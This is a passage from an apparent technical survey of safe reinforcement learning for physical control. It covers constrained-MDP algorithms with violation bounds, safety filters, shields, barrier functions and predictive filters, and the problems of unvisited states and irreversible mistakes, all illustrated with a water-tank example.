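Later work has kept the trust region and changed the constraint. The bound above becomes infinite as γ approaches 1, so it is unhelpful for limits on long-run averages, such as yearly emissions. *ACPO* (2023) develops a version for such averages with its own worst-case bound on violations. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also builds on CPO and is named after Cantelli's inequality, which uses the mean and variance of a quantity to limit the probability that it is far above its mean. The storm policy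 that spends ten minutes over the limit on one day in a hundred has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99. Given only those two numbers, the inequality implies that a ten-minute overrun happens on at most 1 per cent of days.

### How to read a bound on regret or violation

Theorists usually divide learning into K episodes of fixed length, such as days, and prove upper bounds on the total regret and the total violation, which is the cost above the budget. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists several algorithms for which both totals grow no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors.

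Ignoring constants, a total overrun that grows as √K reaches about 100 units after 10,000 episodes. The average is then 0.01 units per episode and still falling, although the total keeps rising. The overrun also comes early, so a plant operator would see the worst of it in the first few months. If it follows the formula, half of the 100 units occur in the first 2,500 episodes, including ten in the first 100.

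The constants can be enormous. For OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, the bound on violation is proportional to

H² √( |S|³ |A| K )

where H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Take a very crude version of the tank with 20 water levels, five valve settings and one decision an hour. After 10,000 days the formula gives 11.5 million units. Yet if each hour costs at most 1, the tank cannot accumulate more than 240,000 units in that time. The formula must hold for the worst possible plant of that size, so a real tank would probably do far better, but the bound can't tell the operators how much better.

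### Starting from a safe baseline

OptCMDP exceeds the budget because it is optimistic. It runs the policy that would be best if the plant were as favourable as the data allow, which includes assuming low costs where it has little data. OptPess-LP, an algorithm by Liu and colleagues, is also optimistic about reward but is pessimistic about cost. It stays within the budget throughout learning with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a chance of failure that the engineers choose.

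The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. After N tries, its uncertainty about the result is proportional to 1/√N, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many tries. It adds a margin, which is a multiple of the uncertainty, to each policy's estimated cost, and allows only policies whose pessimistic cost, the sum of the two, is within the budget. Suppose late draining has an estimated cost of 0.7 minutes and a margin of 0.5. Its pessimistic cost is 1.2, above the budget of 1, so it is not allowed. With four times as much data, the margin shrinks to 0.25. If the estimate is still 0.7, the pessimistic cost is 0.95 and the policy is allowed.

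Pessimism alone would discourage the controller from trying unfamiliar actions, so it might never collect the data it needs. The algorithm therefore also adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward. Among the policies that pass the cost test, it runs the one with the highest reward, including the bonus.

At first the uncertainty is so large that no policy passes, so the algorithm needs a safe baseline, a policy the engineers already know is within the budget. It plays the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. By then similar policies also pass, and the algorithm can begin to move away from the baseline.

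The proof depends on all of these assumptions:

- The plant has a finite number of states and actions, and the controller observes the state exactly.
- Learning proceeds in episodes of equal length, each starting from the same known distribution of states.
- The transition probabilities, average rewards and average costs are unknown but do not change from one episode to the next.
- Average rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1, and the measurement noise averages zero and rarely takes extreme values.
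- The engineers know the budget, and they know a baseline whose expected cost is strictly below it. The main proof also assumes that they know this cost, though an extension relaxes that.

A valve that slowly clogs violates the third assumption. This guarantee holds only if the plant stays the same, but changes in the plant are one of the main reasons to learn online.

"No violation" is also a weaker guarantee here than most engineers would expect. It applies to each policy's expected cost, not to what happens on a given day, so even the storm policy has no violation by these papers' definition.

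The baseline phase may be very long. The slack is the gap between the baseline's cost and the budget. When it is at most 1, the proven limit on the phase's length is proportional to H⁴|S|³|A| divided by the square of the slack. For the crude tank with a slack of 1, this comes to 13 billion days. DOPE, the algorithm of Bura and colleagues, reduces it to 660 million days. DOPE is also optimistic about the plant's transitions, choosing the most favourable ones that fit the data, and it inflates the costs enough to compensate.

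Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on small simulated problems, including one with three states and one in which the controller managed a media player's buffer of up to 20 packets. OptCMDP exceeded the budget, while DOPE and OptPess-LP did not. OptPess-LP used its baseline for so long that it learned little, whereas DOPE stopped using its baseline sooner. Baselines closer to the budget led to slightly lower regret, even though they make the regret bound worse. This is probably because a less cautious baseline performs better while the controller has to use it.

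### When engineers have no baseline

AlwaysSafe (Simão et al., 2021) uses a different kind of prior knowledge. It assumes that engineers have an exact model of the part of the plant that affects the cost. For a robot arm that can overheat, this might be a model of how often the motor has run in the past hour, without any information about the arm's task.

From this model, AlwaysSafe calculates a policy that respects the budget from the first episode. That policy may collect little reward because it ignores anything that affects only the reward. AlwaysSafe also calculates a policy from everything it has learned so far, and finds the highest expected cost it could have under any plant consistent with the data. If that cost is within the budget, the controller uses the learned policy. The best policies often use the whole budget, so even slight uncertainty makes them fail this check. A variant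 of AlwaysSafe lowers the budget step by step until it finds a policy that passes.

Simão proves that AlwaysSafe has no violations with probability 1 − δ. The guarantee is again in terms of expected cost and assumes a finite plant that does not change. AlwaysSafe stayed within the budget in his experiments, though he used narrower uncertainty ranges than the proof requires.

Critics can object that such a model removes much of the reason for learning on the plant. AlwaysSafe could learn the daily pattern of electricity prices, but engineers would have to include the upstream factory in its model in advance. Simão answers that nobody should deploy reinforcement learning without thoroughly understanding what makes the plant unsafe. This is persuasive for a robot with a known overheating limit, but less so for a chemical process that engineers struggle to model.

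Liu and colleagues cannot rule out violations if engineers know only that a strictly safe policy exists and what its cost would be. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, penalizes cost and tightens the cost limit by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number. Over K episodes, these margins add up to an amount proportional to √K, which is enough to cancel the overrun from estimation errors. The total violation stays below a constant however long learning continues, and the violations occur in the early episodes.

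This total is net, so days under the budget can still offset days over it. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) also uses shrinking margins, but keeps the strong violation nearly constant. Its guarantee extends to the latest policy, not just the average of all policies so far, which matters if the controller would otherwise keep switching between early and late draining. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses learning with a slightly larger budget, which makes learning easier but permits a small violation, and with a slightly smaller one, which leaves room for error.

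### Better baselines and larger plants

A baseline that only just meets the budget leaves little room to explore. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, show how much this costs. Let m be the slack of the known baseline and ρ the largest slack that any policy could achieve. Their algorithm first searches for a policy with a slack of at least ρ/2, keeping to the budget as it does so, and then uses that policy as its new baseline. Constants and logarithms aside, the regret after K episodes is

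√K/ρ + 1/(mρ)

With m = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 episodes, the formula gives 400. Keeping the original baseline would give √K/m, or 10,000. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on the formula by more than logarithmic factors, so some loss from a poor baseline is unavoidable. Their result holds even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as electricity prices might, but it requires the plant and the distribution of its costs to stay the same.

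They call their limits "hard constraints", but these too apply to expected cost. The algorithm can run policies that may exceed the budget, because it chooses at random between the baseline and a new policy at the start of each episode, with probabilities set to keep the average within budget. If the budget is 1, the baseline costs at most 0.8 and a new policy might cost 1.2, it runs each with probability one half. The average is then at most 1, but the expected cost may be 1.2 in episodes that use the new policy. The guarantee is therefore unsuitable for an operator who needs the expected cost of every episode to stay within budget.

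All of these algorithms except CPO and the basic Lagrangian method need a list of states, which is impractical for a plant with dozens of sensors. Kitamura and colleagues remove this requirement for linear CMDPs. With high probability, their algorithm keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, and its regret still grows as √K. Earlier algorithms for this setting either violated the constraint or needed computing time that grew exponentially with the length of an episode.

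Like Liu and colleagues, they combine optimism about reward with pessimism about safety, and search for the smallest weight on safety that passes the pessimistic test. If even the largest weight fails, the controller runs its safe baseline. The number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with K and does not depend on the number of states. For an hourly controller with ten features and a slack of 1, the formula still gives about 330 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Dividing the water level more finely would not increase that number.

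This approach requires a strong assumption about the plant. Engineers must know a short list of features for every state and action, and the probability of each next state must be a weighted sum of those features. The tank's transition probabilities need not meet this condition, even though its equation is linear in the level and the valve opening. Rewards and costs must also be linear in the features, there can be only one constraint, and the number of actions must be finite.

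Engineers who train a neural network on a real plant can seldom show that these conditions hold. They can still use CPO or a Lagrangian method, but they will have no proof that the controller will stay within its budget while it learns unless they add a safety filter that checks each action separately.

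## The case for learning online behind a safety filter

A safety filter sits between the policy and the plant and checks every proposed action. If an action could lead to a violation, the filter replaces it with a safe one. Supporters of this design want to separate safety from learning. Engineers verify the filter before they switch the plant on, and a learning algorithm can then change the policy at any time.

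For the water tank, the filter can enforce the smallest valve opening that is safe with the strongest inflow and the weakest valve:

u ≥ (x − 9)/1.2

At 9.6 m this comes to 0.5. If the policy outputs 0.7, the filter passes the command on, but if it outputs 0.2, the filter opens the valve to 0.5.

The learning algorithm cannot change this rule. The proof that the rule keeps the water at or below 10 m doesn't depend on the policy, so it covers an untrained network, a policy ruined by an update and a policy with a programming error. The guarantee also holds at every minute, whereas a cost budget limits only an average.

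### Using data to relax the filter

Measurements from the plant can make the filter less conservative. Suppose the tank starts at 9.6 m and the valve is half open for a minute. A meter shows afterwards that the inflow was 0.40 m, and the level ends at 9.05 m. The valve has therefore removed 0.95 m, so the gain b is about 1.9. If the measurement errors add up to no more than 5 cm, b lies between 1.8 and 2.0. The filter can now divide by 1.8 instead of 1.2, so at 9.6 m it requires an opening of only 0.33.

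In a long storm this saves no energy, because the outflow has to match the inflow under either limit, but it does let the controller store more water. If b is really 1.8 and the policy always opens the valve as little as the filter allows, the water settles at 9.67 m under the old limit and at 10 m under the new one. The controller can use the extra third of a metre to wait for the storm to pass or for electricity to get cheaper. It gained this storage by learning about the plant, and the water never exceeded 10 m in the process.

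However, a filter that uses new data is no longer fixed, so engineers also have to verify the estimation step, including the claim that the errors never exceed 5 cm. If they can't, they can keep 1.2 in the filter and let only the policy learn.

The tank is unusually easy because the filter only needs to look one minute ahead. Schoellig and colleagues point out that on most plants, a state can satisfy the limit now and still make a later violation unavoidable. A filter therefore needs a safe set, meaning a set of states from which some available action always keeps the plant inside the set. For the tank, this set contains every level up to 10 m. If the gain could be as low as 0.9, it would be empty, because a long enough storm would flood the tank from any level.

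### Shields computed from a finite model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) finds the safe set by solving a game between the controller and the plant. Engineers supply the safety rules and an abstraction, a coarse model of the plant with a finite number of states. The controller chooses actions, and the plant responds in the worst way the abstraction allows. The algorithm identifies every state from which the plant can force a violation, and the remaining states form the safe set. The filter, called a shield, permits an action only if every possible response keeps the plant in that set.

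Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Opening the inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, while users draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of full inflow would take the tank from 93 to 99 litres, but from 94 it could reach the limit of 100. A filter that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 97 litres and could not close it in time.

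The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand. The learner has to discover this relationship, but the shield doesn't need it. A shield's model can therefore be much simpler than the plant, as long as it allows for everything the plant might do that affects safety.

Engineers can place the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after the learner, where it replaces unsafe choices. A shield placed after the learner also works with a policy that is already trained.

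A coarse abstraction makes the shield more cautious. Suppose engineers divide the report's 10 m tank into bands of 25 cm and let the valve move only in quarter steps. A level of 9.6 m falls in the band from 9.5 to 9.75 m, so the shield has to treat it as 9.75 m. That level requires an opening of 0.625, which rounds up to 0.75, although 0.5 would have been enough for the actual level.

### Control barrier functions

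A barrier function describes the safe set without dividing it into bands. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the tank, h(x) = 10 − x. The filter requires that

h(x′) − h(x) ≥ −α h(x)

where x′ is the next state and α is a number above 0 and at most 1. The plant may therefore use up at most a fraction α of its remaining margin in one step, so h can never fall from positive to negative. Among the actions that satisfy this inequality, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal:

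minimise (u − u_policy)² subject to h(x′) − h(x) ≥ −α h(x)

With the strongest inflow and the weakest valve, the inequality for the tank becomes

u ≥ (1 − α(10 − x))/1.2

If α is 1, this is the earlier filter, which requires a valve opening of 0.5 at 9.6 m. If α is 0.5, the filter requires an opening of 0.67 at that level and starts opening the valve at 8 m. A smaller α slows the plant down earlier but reduces performance somewhat.

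This optimisation is usually small enough to solve at every step. When time is continuous and the action enters the dynamics linearly, it is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) present it in *Control Barrier Functions* as a way to make an existing controller safe with the smallest possible change.

Engineers need to know the dynamics and have a valid h, which means that every safe state must have an action that satisfies the inequality. The distance to the limit is a valid h for the tank but not for a plant with momentum. If h is the distance to a buffer, it is still positive for a train 50 m away, but a train travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 200 m to stop. A valid h would subtract the braking distance from the distance to the buffer.

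Ames and colleagues show that barrier functions exist under mild conditions. If some controller can keep the plant inside a bounded set with a smooth boundary, the function that describes the set is a barrier function. However, finding the set is most of the engineering work for a complicated plant, and the theorem doesn't provide a method for doing so.

### Predictive safety filters

Wabersich and Zeilinger avoid computing a large safe set in advance. Their filter, which they describe in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), accepts a proposed action only if it can find a backup plan that starts with that action and ends somewhere safe. At each step it solves

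minimise (u₀ − u_policy)²

subject to x₁, …, x_T staying within the limits and x_T lying in S

Here u₀ is the first action of the plan, x₁ to x_T are the states that the model predicts over the next T steps, and S is a small terminal set in which engineers already know how to keep the plant safe. The filter applies only u₀ and then makes a new plan. If it can't find one, it follows the previous plan, which still leads to S.

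Suppose the tank's engineers have proved only that once the water is at or below 9 m, a fully open valve keeps it there. At 9.6 m, an opening of 0.5 could let the water rise to 10 m in one minute. Opening the valve fully would then lower it by at least 0.2 m a minute, returning it to 9 m within five more minutes. A filter that plans six minutes ahead therefore accepts 0.5. A filter that plans only three minutes ahead has two minutes left after the first action, so the water must be at or below 9.4 m when that action ends. This filter has to open the valve fully at once.

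Longer plans give the policy more freedom but take more computing time and require a model that stays accurate for longer. The terminal set can be simple, such as the neighbourhood of a steady operating point or a condition that experienced operators know to be safe. Schoellig and colleagues describe a variant that needs less computation, called model predictive shielding, which simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for the best plan.

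### Safe sets that grow with data

SafeOpt, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), starts with a few settings that engineers know to be safe and expands this safe set by experiment. It assumes that similar settings give similar results. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a range of likely values for each setting, and tries a new setting only if the worst value in that range is safe. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, it tries the one with the most uncertain result.

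A simplified version for the tank doesn't need the assumption that outflow is proportional to the valve opening. With the water at 9.6 m and full inflow, the valve must remove at least 0.6 m a minute. Suppose the operators have always used an opening of 0.6, and engineers know that closing the valve by 0.1 never reduces the outflow by more than 0.2 m a minute. The measured outflow at 0.6 is 1.08 m a minute, with an error of at most 0.02, so the true outflow is at least 1.06. That is 0.46 more than required, so any opening down to 0.37 must be safe. A test at 0.37 measures an outflow of 0.666 m a minute, which extends the safe range down to 0.347. The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks, and the search stops near 0.344. The true limit is 0.333, and measurement error accounts for the difference.

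The whole argument depends on the smoothness bound. If the valve had a worn spot where the flow suddenly dropped, the test at 0.37 could flood the building. An overly cautious bound is safe but slows learning.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea from single settings to whole policies. Engineers supply a rough model, smoothness bounds, an initial policy that is safe in a small region, and a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the plant returns to its resting point. A Gaussian process learns the model's errors. The safe set is the largest region, bounded by a fixed value of the Lyapunov function, in which that function falls under every model within the error range. The controller collects data inside the region, which lets the region grow. In a simulation, the method improved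 a neural network that balanced a pendulum, and the pendulum never fell. The guarantee holds with high probability, provided the smoothness assumptions are correct.

### How a filter affects the policy behind it

A filter can deprive the learner of useful information. At 9.6 m, the tank's filter changes proposed openings of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.5, so all three produce the same result and reward. The learner therefore gets no signal that 0.4 was nearly right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this "action aliasing" and study how it depends on where the filter is placed in the learning algorithm.

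Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment, in which case the learner observes only the effects of its proposed actions. Alternatively, they can make the filter the last layer of the policy, so that the algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the final action. But when a proposed action is unsafe, moving it slightly towards or away from the safe set often doesn't change the final action. The calculated effect is then zero, and the policy stops improving in that direction.

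Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is placed in the environment or inside the policy. They then compared the two arrangements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and building energy management, with seven training runs for each setting. For A2C, a learning algorithm whose policy samples actions from a learned distribution, the two arrangements are mathematically identical. For TD3, whose policy is deterministic, placing the filter in the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, and several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge.

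The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the final action. With a weight of 1, a proposal of 0.2 in the tank would incur a penalty of 0.09 and a proposal of 0.4 only 0.01, so the penalty indicates which proposal is closer to safe. With similar corrections, the filter inside the policy matched or beat the filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. For most projects, a filter in the environment with a modest penalty is probably the better starting point. The weight needs careful tuning, since a large one sharply reduced performance on the pendulum.

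Without a penalty for blocked actions, the policy can come to depend on the filter. The tank's reward is −u, so a policy that always proposes a shut valve does well, because the filter opens the valve just enough to prevent a flood. Without the filter, the tank would flood. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this dependence and require the shield to stay on after learning ends. They note that even punishing blocked actions does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them.

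Supporters reply that the plant needs only one safe component, the filter, which engineers have verified. This is reasonable as long as the filter works. But safety engineers normally want several independent layers of protection, and a policy that relies on its filter doesn't add one. A penalty restores some of that protection without proving anything about the policy.

### Blending two controllers

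A filter that intervenes abruptly can also disturb learning. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the replacement is gradual. Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the learner's action with that of a controller that engineers have certified as safe:

final action = (1 − λ) · learner's action + λ · safe action

The weight λ is 0 well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge. The learner also adjusts how sharply λ rises, so it can keep control for longer where the safe controller performs poorly. As λ increases, the learner's actions become less random, so it explores less near the edge.

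Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with an unfiltered learner, a hard switch to the same safe controller, and a barrier-function filter. The table gives the average return over five runs, with total violations in brackets.

| Method | Cart-pole | Blood glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 479 (74) | −155 (24) | 0.6 (2,437) | 602 (1,896) |
| Hard switch | 385 (0) | −124 (0) | 17.5 (50) | 1,881 (0.2) |
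| Barrier filter | 448 (44) | −143 (13) | 132 (877) | 13 (17,502) |
| AutoSafe | 478 (0) | −131 (0) | 741 (0) | 2,015 (0) |

Blending helped most on the quadrotor. The hard switch did slightly better on blood glucose, so a gradual transition isn't always an advantage. The barrier filter's h was the plain distance to each limit, with no account of speed, and its optimisation often had no solution near the edge, so its results are weak evidence about barrier functions in general. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the filter.

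AutoSafe also ran on a physical cart-pole, a cart that balances an upright pole by moving along a track. A small Raspberry Pi computer computed an action 50 times a second, while a workstation updated the policy. In three runs the controller improved without unsafe behaviour, and λ fell as it relied less on the safe controller. AutoSafe therefore learned online on real hardware, though only on a small laboratory machine.

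Blending can let a plant exceed its safety limit if the plant's state changes a lot between decisions. Suppose the tank's safe action is a fully open valve, and the margin falls from 1 at 9 m to 0 at 10 m. At 9.6 m, the gentlest setting in the experiments gives λ = 0.48. If the learner proposes a shut valve, the blend opens it only 48%, and in the worst case the water reaches 10.03 m. AutoSafe allows an extra check on the proposed action that sets λ to 1 when a violation is imminent, and the tank would need this check. The problem is much smaller at 50 decisions a second, because the plant changes so little between decisions.

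### When the filter's model is wrong

The main objection to safety filters is that their guarantees depend on a model. Bouvier (2024), in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that filters that correct actions need a precise model of the dynamics, and that people who turn to reinforcement learning typically don't have one. Shields have the same weakness. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof that a shield prevents violations holds only while the plant behaves as the shield's abstract model allows.

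Engineers can reply that a filter needs only bounds, not a precise model. The tank's filter works for every gain from 1.2 to 2.0. If the gain is actually 1.1, the filter's assumed range is wrong, but the error doesn't build up. A policy that opens the valve as little as the filter allows would let the water settle at 10.09 m in a long storm, 9 cm above the limit. Whether that matters depends on how much wall there is above the limit. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives general conditions under which a disturbed plant stays within a set somewhat larger than the intended one.

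A predictive filter can fail more abruptly. Suppose the tank's filter plans three minutes ahead, and an inflow above the assumed maximum raises the water to 9.7 m. Fully opening the valve is guaranteed to lower the water only to 9.1 m in three minutes, so no plan reaches the terminal set at 9 m and the optimisation has no solution. The previous plan may not reach the set either, because it didn't allow for the extra water. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can cause such a failure. They add a second optimisation that always has a solution because it allows violations but penalises them. It steers the plant back to states from which the original filter can plan again, but doesn't guarantee that the plant stays safe in the meantime.

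If engineers have no model, they can learn one from logged data before the policy starts to learn. In *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a group of neural networks learns the dynamics from a million recorded transitions. Each network predicts the next state and the likely spread around it. A barrier filter then shifts the average prediction by a multiple of the average spread and checks the resulting pessimistic prediction. If the model predicted a level of 9.8 m with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a filter with a margin of two standard deviations would treat it as 9.9 m.

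Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE on three simulated walking and running robots with speed limits. They trained each policy for a million steps, in five runs. CAPSULE had fewer violations than three cost-budget methods with their budgets set to zero, and similar returns. It still had some violations, partly because the filter can relax its inequality, at a high penalty, when no action satisfies it.

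The margin is also weaker than it looks. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they exceed a margin of two standard deviations on the unsafe side in 2.3 per cent of steps. A tank that ran right at its limit all day would exceed it about 33 times. CAPSULE averages the spread that each network predicts, so the margin leaves out how much the networks' predictions differ, which is often the best warning that the plant has entered a state the data hardly cover. Filters with learned models can reduce violations considerably, but their guarantees are weaker than those of a filter with proven bounds.

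### The cost of caution

A safety filter guards against the worst case, so it will often intervene when nothing would have gone wrong. Critics say this gives up much of the benefit of learning, especially when the best policy runs close to the safety limit.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. For every action a shield blocks, there is some plant consistent with the abstraction in which that action would risk a violation. Making the filter less cautious therefore requires more information about the plant. For example, an upstream flow meter might guarantee that the next minute's inflow won't exceed 0.6. At 9.6 m, the filter would then require an opening of 0.17 instead of 0.5. An ordinary forecast would not be enough, because the filter needs a bound that always holds.

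Whether the filter's remaining caution is acceptable depends on the alternative. On a real plant where a single violation is unacceptable, an unfiltered learner isn't an option, so the fair comparison is with a cautious frozen controller. The filter may seem to limit performance a lot if it is compared instead with an unfiltered learner in a simulator.

### Plants with many variables

Safe sets become hard to compute as the number of state variables grows. The most thorough method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the violations to find the largest safe set, usually on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, the tank needs 100 points, but a quadrotor with 12 state variables needs 10²⁴. Shields have a similar problem. A shield for two of the hot-water tanks would need a game with about 360,000 states, and a shield for three would need 218 million, unless engineers could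 treat the tanks separately.

The other constructions avoid the grid but have their own drawbacks. A barrier function takes less computation, but it usually covers only part of the largest safe set and is hard to find for nonlinear plants. For the 12-variable quadrotor, Cao and colleagues approximated the dynamics as linear and used a standard optimisation to compute an ellipsoidal safe set and a matching controller, which are only as reliable as the approximation. A predictive filter does its calculation during operation and has to finish before the next action is due. At 50 actions a second, that leaves 20 milliseconds to solve a problem that may be difficult if the dynamics are nonlinear.

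Splitting the plant into parts helps if their safety limits don't interact much. Markgraf and colleagues suggest solving the parts in parallel. Another approach is to train a neural network to represent the barrier function, since networks handle many variables well. But Bouvier objects that testing alone can't show that the network is a valid barrier, because engineers would have to check it at every state. Until they prove it valid over whole regions, its guarantee covers only the states they have checked.

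## Why constraints are hard to learn on a running plant

If engineers cannot build a verified filter, the learning algorithm has to keep the plant within its limits. Better algorithms and faster computers solve only part of this problem, because the plant often has to enter a dangerous state to produce the data that would reveal the danger.

### Unvisited states

Two hypothetical water tanks behave identically up to a water level of 9.5 m, with a valve gain of 1.2. Above that level, the first tank keeps the same gain, but in the second the water covers an air vent, so the drain runs less freely and the gain falls to 0.8. A controller that stays below 9.5 m collects the same data from both tanks, however long it runs, so it can't learn from that data which tank it is controlling.

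In a storm, with full inflow and the valve fully open, the water level falls by 0.2 m a minute in the first tank but rises by 0.2 m a minute in the second. If the second tank starts at 9.6 m, it reaches 9.8 m after one minute and 10 m after two, and it overflows in the third.

An algorithm that has the same data from both tanks has to treat them alike. If it lets the water rise above 9.5 m whatever the weather, it will eventually flood the second tank. If it never lets the water rise above 9.5 m, neither tank floods, but the first tank's owner permanently loses half a metre of storage. No algorithm can avoid both outcomes without more information.

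This argument applies most strictly to a hard limit, because the controller must then allow for a storm at any minute. Under a cost budget, it could raise the water to 9.6 m in a dry spell and measure the outflow, though it would still run a small risk of a storm. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur et al., 2024) makes the more general point that no algorithm can explore an unknown constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) without violations unless it makes further assumptions, because it cannot know that an action is unsafe before trying it.

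A safe baseline is one such assumption, but on its own it permits only very slow exploration. Suppose the budget is 1 minute of overflow a day, the baseline averages 0.5 minutes and the engineers know nothing about a new policy. At worst, the new policy would cause overflow for all 1,440 minutes of the day. A controller that chooses between the two at random each morning can therefore run the new policy on only about one day in 2,900.

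Faster exploration needs an assumption that links visited states to unvisited ones, such as the smoothness bound in SafeOpt. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses a probabilistic belief in which uncertainties about different states are correlated. If engineers believe that a valve has the same gain at every level, a measurement at 9 m also applies at 9.8 m. Researchers usually treat each state's uncertainty as independent because this simplifies the computation, but then a thousand visits to 9 m give no information about 9.8 m. The linking assumption has to be true, because an engineer who assumed a single gain for the second tank would flood it.

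The survey by Wachi and colleagues shows how much safety proofs depend on such assumptions. It lists 18 online algorithms for a budget on expected cost. Only one, DOPE, has a proof of safety during training. Five have a proof that covers only the policy after convergence, and 12 have no safety proof. Of the eight algorithms listed for a fixed limit that must hold at every step, seven have proofs of safety both during training and after convergence. Meeting a limit at every step is the harder problem, but the algorithms for it are given more information at the start, such as a smoothness bound or a region that engineers already know to be safe.

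### Irreversible mistakes

Most exploration algorithms assume that the plant is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Under this assumption, the controller can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before an algorithm had explored them properly. A novice pilot keeps a model helicopter low enough that it will land safely if the motor is switched off, but the assumption of ergodicity gives no basis for this precaution.

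They propose a different rule, under which a policy is δ-safe if a return policy can bring the plant back to its home state with probability at least δ after the experiment stops at a random time. Suppose the tank's home state is 9 m, a long storm is under way and the engineers think there is a 5 per cent chance that they have the weaker tank. From 9.6 m, the chance of returning without an overflow is 95 per cent. A policy that goes there would be δ-safe for δ = 0.9 but not for δ = 0.99.

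Moldovan and Abbeel show that several simpler rules fail. For example, a list of safe states and actions is not enough, because safety can depend on how often the controller repeats an action. If a pump has a one-in-five chance of breaking each time it starts, one start meets a safety level of 0.8 but two starts do not.

The controller must also be able to tell which action will return the plant to safety. Suppose one of two emergency drains is blocked, the controller cannot tell which, and there is time to try only one. The unblocked drain would work, but the controller will choose it only half the time.

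An average model can be misleading too. Suppose a relief valve either always works or never works, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so at least one of ten attempts would almost certainly succeed. In reality, if the first attempt fails, the other nine will too.

Even with the right belief about the plant, finding the best safe policy may take too much computation. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This condition uses the average model but subtracts a penalty wherever the transition probabilities are uncertain. The algorithm first solves an ordinary MDP to find the return policy, then a constrained one to find the exploration policy.

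The result is provably δ-safe, though it may rule out some safe exploration. In simulations that included Martian terrain and grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, the method explored better than algorithms that ignored safety. This makes sense because a rover that gets stuck cannot explore any further.

Reversibility is an imperfect definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For example, adding an ingredient to a bioreactor is irreversible, but the process needs it.

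### A price that lags behind the cost

The Lagrangian method increases the penalty weight on a constraint only after measuring a violation, when the controller has already run the policy that caused it. The weight also accumulates past violations, so it keeps rising until the system is back within the limit and then stays too high for a while. Control engineers know this problem from integral feedback, which can overshoot for the same reason.

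Suppose the budget is 25 units per episode and the controller alternates between a policy that costs 10 and one that costs 40. The costs average 25, so the net violation is zero after every pair of episodes. But half the episodes exceed the budget, so the strong violation, which adds up only the overruns, keeps growing. Müller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next, which doesn't undo the crash.

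Learning under a constraint is a game in which the policy is adjusted to raise a quantity and the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint, is adjusted to lower it. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a game in which one player chooses x to make xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly take a small step in the direction that looks best at the time, each joint step is at right angles to the line from the solution to their current position, so they slowly spiral away from the solution. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from it doubles in about 140 steps.

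For a CMDP, the standard theory guarantees only that the average of all the policies so far approaches the best solution. To use that average, the controller has to pick one of the past policies at random for each episode, which in the example would still mean a cost of 40 in half the episodes. Averaging the neural networks' weights doesn't work either. Engineers who want to stop learning and keep the latest policy need a "last-iterate" guarantee, meaning that the latest policy itself approaches the best solution.

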